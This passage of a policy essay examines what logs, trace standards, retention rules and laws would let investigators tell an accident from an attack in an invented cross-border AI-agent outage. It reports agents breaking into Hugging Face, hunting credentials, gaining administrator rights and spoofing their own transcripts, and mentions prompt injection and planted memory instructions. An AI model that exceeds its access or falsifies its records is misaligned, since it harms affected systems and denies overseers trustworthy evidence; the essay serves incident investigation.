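| Amazon Bedrock call logs | Nothing | Does not apply | Already off | The customer, once it turns them on |
| Google Cloud abuse logs | Prompts | Up to 90 days | Depends on the contract | Authorised Google staff, for flagged prompts |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot audit logs | User, time, files opened, agents involved | 180 days | Yes | The customer |
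| Claude Code on a user's machine | Plain-text transcripts | 30 days | The user can change the period | Anyone with access to the user's files |
| Open model on a vendor's own servers | Whatever the vendor sets up | The vendor's choice | Yes | The vendor |

Anthropic deletes ordinary API inputs and outputs within 30 days, if it keeps them at all, but may hold flagged text for up to two years and safety classifier scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. A classifier is unlikely to flag an agent that orders hotel linen. Investigators who ask for records three months after an outage might therefore get the few sessions that looked dangerous and none of the thousands that looked ordinary. They could easily overestimate how much of the activity around the outage was suspicious.

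Some logs also expire before anyone knows they matter. AWS advises customers to keep operational logs for 7 days and records of model calls for 30 to 90 days. OpenAI took nine days to recognise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so a company with seven-day logs would have lost the first two days of a similar intrusion. Thirty-day logs would have covered the whole period. US regulators took almost five months to explain the 2010 flash crash, so in a similar inquiry vendors would have to stop automatic deletion within weeks to preserve the evidence.

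Even a full log may be hard to match with another company's. A Bedrock entry contains the time, the account, the model, the caller's identity, and the full request and response. It has no identifier that would also appear in another company's records, although the caller can attach its own labels and could use one for this purpose. Bedrock also logs calls from only one of its entry points, so a vendor that used another could search its logs in good faith and find no sign of its own agents.

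Microsoft always collects activity data for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, but customers can turn off the audit logs and the retention of message text. Investigators might then learn that an agent acted at 09:03 but not what it had read.

Agent platforms are starting to record more by default. In May 2026, customers who ran agents on AWS's AgentCore service got summary figures automatically but had to set up traces themselves, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data*. AI Radar, a digest of AWS announcements, reports that agents created since 20 July send traces, prompts, inputs and outputs to a single log by default if their code uses a recent version of AWS's tracing software. *I tried out the new feature where Amazon Bedrock AgentCore trace spans* (Jinno, 2026) describes the same change. Google turned on logging from request to response for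 one of its two main ways of calling its Gemini models, and for the other in projects created since 26 October 2026, though the project's owner can turn it off. A vendor that built its agents in the spring may therefore have far fewer records than one that built them in the autumn.

The earlier calculation assumed that investigators could build a joined trace after half of all emergent failures, which now looks optimistic. If each of the three vendors had an independent 50% chance of still holding usable traces, all three would have them only 12.5% of the time. A joined trace would then favour an emergent failure over a directed attack by about 6 to 1 instead of 25 to 1. A failure to join the records would be only weak evidence of an attack, because investigators would usually fail to join them after an emergent failure too.

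### When the provider keeps nothing

Some customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store prompts or responses after answering a request. OpenAI and Anthropic grant these case by case. On Bedrock, customers can choose zero retention themselves for models that allow it, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under such a contract, so it might know that its software had flagged a session but be unable to show investigators what the session contained.

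Providers have a reason to limit these contracts because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic therefore required 30 days' retention when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes the company calling this "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Banks, hospitals and law firms found the rule hard to reconcile with their privacy obligations. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the requirement in September after discussions with more than 100 business customers.

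Both companies now want to leave the stored text with the customer. Anthropic planned to introduce its system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system in which software examines related requests together and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. If OpenAI wants to see the text, the customer can decide whether to share it.

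For an outage inquiry, this has one advantage over an ordinary zero-retention contract: the customer has to set up storage, so a record should exist somewhere. But Vendor B would hold the only copy. A provider's copy is valuable partly because the vendor cannot edit it, and Vendor B would have a strong interest in the inquiry's outcome if its agent had used an administrator's stolen password.

Agents on a user's own computer raise a simpler form of the same problem. Anthropic's Claude Code writes its transcripts to the user's disk as plain text, which the user can change or delete. *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, an Anthropic announcement, describes a test version of a service that lets compliance staff at large companies retrieve a copy from Anthropic's servers. The copy includes prompts, responses, tool activity and a verified user identity, and Anthropic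 keeps it for six years by default. As announced, the service does not cover sessions that run through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

Vendor C runs an open model, so it has no provider to ask for records and no default record-keeping to rely on. It could still end up with the best records of the three, because it can store the model's full chain of thought, which OpenAI and Anthropic usually only summarize for customers. It can also keep the exact version of the model for replays. Nothing obliges it to keep any of this, and nobody else could check whether its records were complete.

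### Whether agents identify themselves

The engineers at the login service would first want to know which requests came from agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected what developers had disclosed about 30 prominent agents by 31 December 2025. Most of the agents did not, by default, disclose to users or outsiders that they were AI systems. An investigator who counted only the visitors that identified themselves as agents would therefore get too low a count.

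Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information on each agent, or 1,350 in total, and found nothing public for 227. The gaps were most common for safety and for how an agent interacts with other systems, including how it identifies itself. The researchers read documentation and tried some demonstrations, but did not test how the agents behaved. Only 4 of the 30 developers sent substantive comments on their entries. An agent with an empty entry may still keep excellent traces, so an investigator cannot use the Index to work out how many platforms hold usable ones.

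The sample also leaves out agents like those in the invented outage. An agent qualified only if it was a general-purpose public product and either attracted wide public interest or came from a large or prominent developer. A small company's delivery-booking agent would fail several of these criteria, and small companies probably publish less about their logging than large ones do.

Nearly all the agents in the AI Agent Index depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a few providers could hold records of most of the agents involved in an outage, if their contracts let them keep any. The index's website adds that events often trigger business agents without anyone's involvement. The instructions behind a cancelled order might then trace back to a rule that an employee wrote months earlier, such as "reorder when the price falls by a third".

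James Perry, who leads incident response at CrowdStrike, described AI infrastructure as "ephemeral, often unlogged" in a summary of his talk for a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute. He sees many investigations, but this is his impression rather than a count, and his company sells help with such incidents.

### Technical standards

Several standards could help investigators connect different companies' records. They differ in what information they carry and whether that information reaches the next company.

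*W3C Trace Context*, a web standard since 2020, defines a header that software adds to each request. The header contains a 32-character trace identifier, a shorter code for the step that sent the request, and a flag showing whether the sender recorded the request. If Vendor B's agent sends the header and the login service logs it, the engineers in Ireland can give Vendor B the identifier and ask which run it belongs to. This works only if every system on the route passes the identifier on. The standard allows a company to replace an outsider's identifier with a new one, and many will prefer to do that for security reasons.

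The header also follows requests, but the invented outage spread through a price. Each agent fetched the price with its own identifier, so the three vendors' traces would share no identifier even if every company had followed the standard. Investigators would have to connect the runs through the price and the time each agent read it.

The *OpenTelemetry* conventions for generative AI standardize the names that traces use for details such as the model, the conversation, the tool an agent called and the number of words or word fragments processed. If Vendor A and Vendor B both follow them, an investigator could search both companies' traces with the same query. But each company keeps the records it collects, and linking them to another company's requires Trace Context or something like it. The conventions also leave out the text of prompts and responses by default, mainly to protect privacy,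 so a vendor could follow them fully and still have no copy of a planted instruction.

Signed requests are designed to let a website identify agents whose operators it has no prior relationship with. In Web Bot Auth, a scheme that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is still drafting, an agent's operator signs part of each request with a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The website uses the public key to check who sent the request. Search Engine Journal reports that Google's web agent has a cryptographic identity as well as a published name and address ranges. Practice varies among other operators, and the blog No Hacks (2026) found no official documentation for two common AI crawlers, Bytespider and xAI's crawler.

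A valid signature would have helped the login service tell Vendor B's agents from hijacked machines pretending to be them. But the signature identifies only the operator, not the customer, the run or the instruction. An agent following a planted instruction would sign its requests as usual, so a valid signature is about equally likely in an emergent failure and a mixed case (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

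NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how existing methods for identifying and authorising software could apply to agents, and how to link an agent's actions to the person or system that authorised them. That link is close to instruction provenance, but the paper gives vendors nothing to implement. The IETF draft *AGTP-LOG* (2026) is more detailed, and proposes a tamper-evident log of when someone creates an agent, changes its status or revokes it. The log could confirm that an agent existed and was still authorised at the time of the outage, but it would not contain the agent's instructions.

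| Standard | What it carries | Does it reach the next company? |
|---|---|---|
| W3C Trace Context | An identifier for the request | Yes, if every system passes it on |
| OpenTelemetry conventions | Details of model and tool calls, with text optional | No |
| Web Bot Auth | Proof of who operates the agent | Yes |
| AGTP-LOG | When an agent came into being, changed status or lost its authorisation | Others could check it, as drafted |

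### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on logs. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The company that provides the system (Article 19) and the organisation that uses it (Article 26) must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and safety components of critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

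None of these requirements would have produced a trace of the invented outage if it had happened in 2026, and the vendors' agents would probably fall outside the high-risk rules later too. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events that help identify risks and monitor their operation, but for most of them it does not list prompts, model outputs or tool calls. A company might comply with a log that shows only when its system ran and which errors occurred. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is much longer than most of the default retention periods in the table, so it would help most where a vendor already records full traces but deletes them early.

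Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them, or within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. A payment failure that is resolved the same day would hardly count as irreversible. Until they have informed the authorities, providers also may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule would help investigators who want to replay a run.

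Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. This duty could apply to the American model provider, but its model worked normally that morning, and it might never learn that its customers' agents were involved, in which case the duty to report would not arise.

A cybersecurity law would probably apply to the Irish login service before any AI law did. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, which member states had to write into national law by October 2024, important digital services must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and, where applicable, indicate whether they suspect a malicious act. The login service would therefore have to give a first opinion on whether the outage was an accident or an attack before Vendor B handed anything over,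 and without any agent traces of its own.

### American state laws, and the other countries

California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include losing control of a model, if this causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The law would not have produced a trace in the invented example, because the vendors do not train frontier models and nobody died. A report would not have included a trace anyway.

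New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting period to 72 hours. Illinois also has a law for frontier developers. Neither law would apply to the three vendors, but both could one day apply to the American model provider. If an undirected intrusion like the one at Hugging Face counted as a reportable incident, the state would learn about it from the developer and might connect it with an unexplained break-in elsewhere.

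Vendor C and the British price feed company would have no comparable duty at home, because Singapore's framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, is voluntary and the United Kingdom has no general AI law. The record of who entered the price would exist only if the price feed company had chosen to keep it.

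## What would have to be recorded before an outage

Investigators would need several records to rule out an adversary as the cause of the login outage, including the price feed company's record of who entered the figure. Nobody can create these records afterwards, so companies have to decide what to keep before an outage happens.

### Working back from the finding

No adversary causes an ordinary fault, an emergent agent failure or an undirected intrusion, so to conclude that no adversary caused an outage, investigators would have to rule out a directed attack and the mixed case. They would also want to know which of the three occurred, because Vendor B's agent could still use the stolen password even though nobody meant any harm.

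To rule out a directed attack, investigators have to trace enough of the traffic to its sources. Suppose the login service could handle 9,000 logins per second and was receiving 10,000 when it first slowed down, before clients began to retry. If investigators can match 9,500 of those logins to agents working for ordinary customers, the matched logins alone exceeded the capacity, and the service would have failed even without the other 500. If they can match only 7,000, an attacker could have sent the 3,000 that brought it down. Investigators can therefore leave some logins unmatched, as long as there are fewer than 1,000, the amount by which the load exceeded the capacity.

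To exclude the mixed case, investigators have to know why the agents acted, so they must read what the agents read and trace where the price came from. In the earlier calculation, a joined trace left a 79% chance of an emergent failure and a 20% chance of the mixed case, in which an intruder had entered a false price. If the price feed company could then show that the price came from a seller's real offer, the chance of an emergent failure would rise to 96% and that of the mixed case would fall to about 3%. This assumes that the company could show such an offer after 90% of emergent failures and directed attacks, and that an intruder could fake one in 10% of mixed cases. These percentages are also invented, but they illustrate how much the diagnosis could depend on one small record at a company that runs no agents.

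The table lists the fields that investigators would need, with the explanation that each helps to exclude.

| Field | Who would record it | What it has to contain | What it helps to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and operator identity | Vendors, login service | The company that runs the agent and the customer account behind it | A directed attack from machines posing as customers' agents |
| Model version | Vendors, model provider | The exact model and settings, and when they last changed | An ordinary fault, such as a bad update to a shared model |
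| Full input | Vendors | Everything the model read, including the text of web pages | A mixed case that began with prompt injection |
| Instruction provenance | Vendors | The chain from each action back to a person, agent or document | A directed attack carried out through the vendors' own agents |
| Tool calls and results | Vendors | Each call, the reply, and which credential the agent used | An undirected intrusion |
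| Shared trace identifier | Vendors, login service | A code that appears in both companies' records of one request | A directed attack hidden among ordinary logins |
| Synchronised time | Everyone | The time of each event and the possible error of the clock | Malware set to start at a fixed time |
| Configuration changes | Login service | Who changed which setting, and when | An ordinary fault, sabotage or an undirected intrusion |
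| Origin of shared data | Price feed company | Who entered each price, and the offer behind it | A mixed case that began with a false price |

Accurate clocks are among the easiest items to provide. If each company's clock can be wrong by up to 50 milliseconds, investigators can put two events at different companies in order only when the recorded times are more than 100 milliseconds apart. That is accurate enough to show whether Vendor A's agents started after their own price checks, and ordinary servers can usually achieve it by synchronising their clocks over the internet. But they have to be synchronising before the outage, and somebody has to record how far off the clocks were.

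### Two proposals for what to keep

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent incident into three groups. System factors include training and the developer's standing instructions. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors occur when the agent overlooks or misreads something, or chooses or carries out a step badly. They also match each kind of record to the causes it can reveal. Users' prompts and outside material mostly help identify contextual factors, while the model's reasoning and actions can help identify causes in all three groups.

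They would have developers and deployers put some of these records in an incident report and keep the rest for investigators who ask. The report would contain redacted logs, the exact model version, non-sensitive settings such as random seeds, and a description of each tool. The company would keep the complete logs, a log of changes to each model version, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. Their example of a tool's state is the contents of a shopping cart, which in the login outage would show what Vendor B's agents were about to buy before the price fell. They suggest a standard retention period that companies extend when an investigation needs it, and a longer one for agents that make purchases or handle money. The longer period would probably apply to all three vendors' agents.

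*Beyond Predictable Paths*, from September 2026, lists 17 elements to record for security incidents, in which someone attacks the agent. The list draws on 23 experts from universities and companies. Compared with Ezell and colleagues, it adds what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, the chain of delegation from the person or agent who started the task, and the messages between agents. Memory matters because an attacker can plant an instruction there weeks before the agent acts on it.

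The list also has separate entries for what a system's designers allowed and what happened. These cover the tools an agent could use and those it used, the planned and actual autonomy of agents, and their planned and actual arrangement. Vendor B's plan might show that an agent could only search, order and log in, while its record of that morning might show that the agent also changed a setting on somebody else's server. An investigator could spot that difference without understanding anything else about the system.

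The list includes the authentication tokens that an agent used, but a log full of working tokens would be a good target for thieves, or for agents like OpenAI's that go looking for credentials. Vendors could instead store a fingerprint of each token, which would let investigators recognise the token without letting anyone log in with it.

Ezell and colleagues assign duties to developers and deployers, whereas *Beyond Predictable Paths* leaves open which elements should be mandatory and how much time before and after an incident the logs should cover.

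Together, the two proposals cover the first five rows of the table well. Their main gap for an outage is that both centre on a single agent or a single system of agents. Neither lists an identifier that two companies share or sets an accuracy for clocks, though *Beyond Predictable Paths* mentions inconsistent clocks as a problem. In the invented outage, the vendors' agents never message one another, so a log of messages between agents would show no contact between the vendors. The login service and the price feed company run no agents, and neither proposal would require them to keep any records.

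### Making a log hard to rewrite

Vendor B would be handing over evidence about its own agent, so it has a reason to change the evidence first. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect changes, though it doesn't prevent them.

Such logs rely on a hash function, which turns any record into a short code, 32 bytes long in the widely used SHA-256. The same record always gives the same code, a change of one letter gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same one. In a hash chain, each code also covers the code before it:

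hᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is record i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. If Vendor B changes record 500, the 500th code and every code after it change.

Vendor B could recalculate those later codes in seconds, so the chain offers little protection unless someone else already holds a recent code. If Vendor B sends its latest code to an outside party every minute, it sends 1,440 codes a day, or about 46 kilobytes. It then can't rewrite anything more than about a minute old without contradicting a code it has already sent.

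A hash chain is awkward to check. To confirm that record 500 belongs to a chain of a million, an auditor has to recalculate nearly a million codes, and needs the other records to do it, most of which concern other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the codes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one code, the root, remains. With four records:

root = H( H(H(r₁) ‖ H(r₂)) ‖ H(H(r₃) ‖ H(r₄)) )

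To prove that record 3 was in the log, Vendor B supplies the record and two codes, H(r₄) and H(H(r₁) ‖ H(r₂)). The auditor computes the root from these and compares it with the root Vendor B sent out before the outage. Doubling the number of records adds only one code to the proof, so a log of n records needs log₂ n codes, rounded up. A proof for one record among a million takes 20 codes, or 640 bytes, without disclosing anyone else's text. Web browsers already rely on public logs with this structure to catch wrongly issued security certificates.

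None of this helps if a record was false when the log received it. OpenAI's agents found a way to make their transcripts show output from a command other than the one they appeared to run. In one case that Wijk and colleagues describe, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". A hash chain would have preserved that false line, and it would not reveal an event that nobody recorded.

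A forged trace is easier to detect if a second party logs the same event. If Vendor B's trace shows 40 logins and the Irish service recorded 55 from the same agent, at least one record is wrong. In the earlier example, the likelihood ratio of a joined trace fell from 25 to 2.5 because an attacker could forge an innocent trace in a fifth of cases. If only one in ten of those attackers could also forge the login service's log to match, the chance of a convincing forgery would fall to 0.02 and the ratio would return to 25.

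The second log adds little if the same intruder can reach both. Wijk and colleagues could check transcripts of the agents' activity against a copy of the message board. But OpenAI took that copy on 20 July, and by 19 July its agents had administrator rights on a cluster running the package server. The researchers think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way, but they cannot rule it out. In October 2026 METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because AIs are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

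### Storing, joining and reading

Storage is the smallest part of the bill. Most of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). If the average was 5 million tokens and a token takes about 4 bytes, all 1,300 come to

1,300 × 5,000,000 × 4 bytes = 26 gigabytes

which fits on a memory stick. At about 2 cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, keeping them costs around 50 cents a month.

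An agent that books deliveries needs much less storage per run, but a vendor may have many more runs. Suppose each run has 100 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens, for a total of 200,000 tokens, or 0.8 megabytes. A vendor with a million runs a day would pay about $2,900 a month to store six months of them, assuming it stores each piece of text once. But the model's input at each step includes all the earlier text, and a poorly designed logging system saves the whole input every time. The 100 steps would then take up 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) tokens, about 50 times as much, and the bill would be roughly $145,000 a month.

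Reading transcripts costs far more than storing them. The 1,300 transcripts would contain about 6.5 billion tokens, so one reading would cost about $32,500 at $5 per million tokens. The roughly $400,000 in credits that Wijk and colleagues used would pay for about twelve readings. An investigation needs many, because analysts have to return to the text with each new question. Wijk and colleagues also needed an unusually high rate limit. OpenAI first allowed them 40 million tokens per minute, at which one reading would have taken about two hours and 40 minutes. By the end it allowed 400 million, which would have reduced the time to about 16 minutes.

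The effort of joining records is harder to estimate because people have to do the work. The part of OpenAI's package server used as the message board held about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million of them were agents' messages, mostly in fragments, which came to some 70,000 messages and files after analysis. The researchers could find them because agents happened to begin their messages with "zz". They also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had put the datasets together. This work covered one server at one cooperating company. In the login outage, investigators would have to deal with at least five companies that use different names for the same things, and with each company's lawyers.

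A shared trace identifier would remove much of this work, since a computer can match two identical codes almost instantly. To test the matching before an outage, Vendor A could send a marked test order through the login service once a year and measure how long the two companies take to reconstruct it from their own records.

### Three precedents

Other industries have built shared records after a disaster, and their experience suggests how long it might take here.

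After the 2010 flash crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decided that US share markets needed a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, to track every order from placement to cancellation or sale. It adopted the rule requiring the database in July 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan for it in November 2016. The first contractor lost the job in 2019, and brokers began reporting in June 2020, ten years after the crash. The SEC had estimated that the system would cost the industry about $2.4 billion upfront and $1.7 billion a year, though firms were already spending nearly that much each year on older reporting systems. The central database alone eventually cost more than $200 million a year, several times its original estimate.

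Regulators can now see orders across markets without asking hundreds of firms, and brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of the official time. SEC staff used the data in their report on GameStop trading in January 2021. That report still took until October, so better records did not make the analysis quick. The arguments over privacy also continued, and in 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers.

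On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The joint US and Canadian task force had to put thousands of pieces of data in chronological order, but many of the recorders' clocks did not agree. In its final report, published in April 2004, the task force said synchronised recorders would have made the work much faster and easier, and recommended making them compulsory. It also looked for an attacker, because computer worms were spreading at the time and somebody had claimed responsibility in al-Qaeda's name, but found no evidence that malicious actors had caused the blackout.

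From 2009, the US government and the utilities spent more than $300 million on projects that put over a thousand synchronised measuring units on the grid. A compulsory standard took effect in 2016, requiring recorders at selected sites to keep within 2 milliseconds of universal time. Owners had until 2022, 19 years after the 2003 blackout, to comply fully. It is hard to say how much time this has saved investigators, because no blackout of that size has hit the region since. The Iberian grid had too few precise units when it blacked out in 2025, and investigators again could not fully reconstruct the oscillations.

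Flight recorders are the closest model for what an outage across borders would need, because an international agreement governs who reads them. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention puts the country where an aircraft came down in charge of the investigation. The countries of registration, operation, design and manufacture may each send a representative, and the lead country should publish a final report within 12 months if it can. The investigation is meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. A recorder costs little compared with an airliner, but finding one can be expensive. After Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, searchers needed almost two years and tens of millions of euros to recover its recorders.

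Malaysia Airlines flight 17 was a harder test of the rules, because the suspected cause was an attack. The aircraft broke up in July 2014 over a part of eastern Ukraine that a Russian-backed armed group controlled. Ukraine handed the lead in the investigation to the Netherlands, which had lost the most citizens. The armed group gave the recorders to Malaysian officials, and a British laboratory read them with investigators from several countries, who found no sign of tampering. The sound recorded in the last milliseconds reached the cockpit microphones at slightly different times, which showed that it came from outside the aircraft. In October 2015 the Dutch Safety Board concluded that a Russian-made Buk missile had destroyed the aircraft.

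Russia rejected the conclusion, but that left it disputing a neutral, published measurement that investigators from several countries had made together. Investigators of the login outage would have no such arrangement, because no rule gives any of the seven countries the lead.

### Objections

Full inputs will contain customers' messages and addresses and sometimes their passwords, and European law requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. Ezell and colleagues propose that companies keep the full log but report only a redacted one, which solves part of the problem. A vendor can also encrypt each customer's text with a separate key and calculate the hashes from the encrypted version. If the customer later has a right to deletion, the vendor destroys the key. The rest of the log still passes every check, but investigators lose that customer's text for good. Even with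 encryption, lawmakers would have to decide how many days of stored conversations are worth the intrusion.

Companies also worry about trade secrets. Investigators of an outage mostly need inputs, actions and times, and can do without the details of how a developer trained its model. The chain of thought is the difficult part. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but publish only 30 raw excerpts, so the researchers paraphrased others. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that an attacker might provoke an incident to force a competitor's secrets into a report. It recommends different levels of detail for the public, researchers and courts. It also points to the EU's rules on aviation incidents, which require people to report, remove identifying details and protect the person reporting from punishment.

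A delivery-booking company with five engineers won't build a Merkle tree, but it doesn't have to if the platform that runs its agents builds one by default. The storage bill above suggests that money would not be the obstacle, but answering investigators might be. The Spanish inquiry into the 2025 blackout sent companies 770 requests, and a small vendor could spend weeks answering a fraction of that number. Investigators could bring their own staff to search the records, as the Spanish cybersecurity teams did at the control centres.

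With open models, no model provider holds a second copy of the records. The login service could still obtain records by offering high limits to clients that identify their operator and pass on a trace identifier, while limiting all other clients to a combined total of, say, 500 logins per second. An attacker hiding among the unidentified clients could then cause an outage only if the service was already close to overload. The drawback is that people with unusual software, or with good reasons to stay anonymous, would wait longer to log in.

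The records are weakest against an adversary who behaves like a customer. Someone could open 5,000 accounts with Vendor B, tell each agent to reorder whenever the price falls by a third, and wait for a day when it does. Every instruction would be genuine, every signature would be valid, and the joined trace would lead back to what look like ordinary shops. Investigators would have to look beyond the agents' logs and check when the accounts were opened, who paid for them and whether anyone wanted the linen. They could also subtract those accounts' logins from the total. If the rest would still have exceeded the capacity, they could say that the outage would have happened without an adversary, but not that no adversary took part.

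Finally, a government may refuse to believe a foreign company's logs. Sending its codes to parties in several countries before the outage would have stopped Vendor C from rewriting its records after the accusation, but not from writing false ones from the start, perhaps on its own government's orders. A suspicious government would do better to compare Vendor C's records with those of the login service in Ireland and the victims in Germany, Australia and Canada, because one state would find it hard to falsify all of them consistently. A government with a political reason to blame someone can still ignore the comparison, as Russia did with the Dutch findings.

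### Who would get to read the records

On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate serious incidents in which agents acted against people's intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the proposal says these researchers should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts or use the environments to reconstruct events, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months and suggests quicker, narrower ones to establish the basic facts.

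The proposal is about why an agent misbehaved. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues for looking closely because a harmful action does not by itself show that a model knowingly acted against its developer, and researchers investigating worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. An outage inquiry would seldom need the training data, but it would need to run the models to replay the agents' decisions with one input changed.

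The Hugging Face investigation, which began the day after the proposal appeared, provided only part of this access. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts and conversations with staff, but not the deactivated model, and their scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. They worked by agreement with OpenAI, which could have refused. METR had obtained better publishing terms for its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Participating companies had no right to approve the industry-wide publication, though METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

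In Common Dreams, two experts argue that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the systems and work with outside specialists such as METR. That body would help investigate Vendor B and the American model provider, but it would have little power over the login service in Ireland or Vendor C in Singapore.

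Countries that have joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime can ask one another to preserve data quickly, before the slower legal process of obtaining it. They can do this only for criminal matters, so investigators would have to suspect a crime to get records preserved this way, even though the records might show that no crime took place.

Contracts could cover part of the gap. The Irish login service already has an agreement with every company whose agents use it, wherever that company is. The agreement could require each company to keep its traces for 90 days, stop deleting them when the service declares an outage, and open them to an agreed investigator. The contract would have to name an investigator other than the login service, because an inquiry may find that the service had bought too little capacity.
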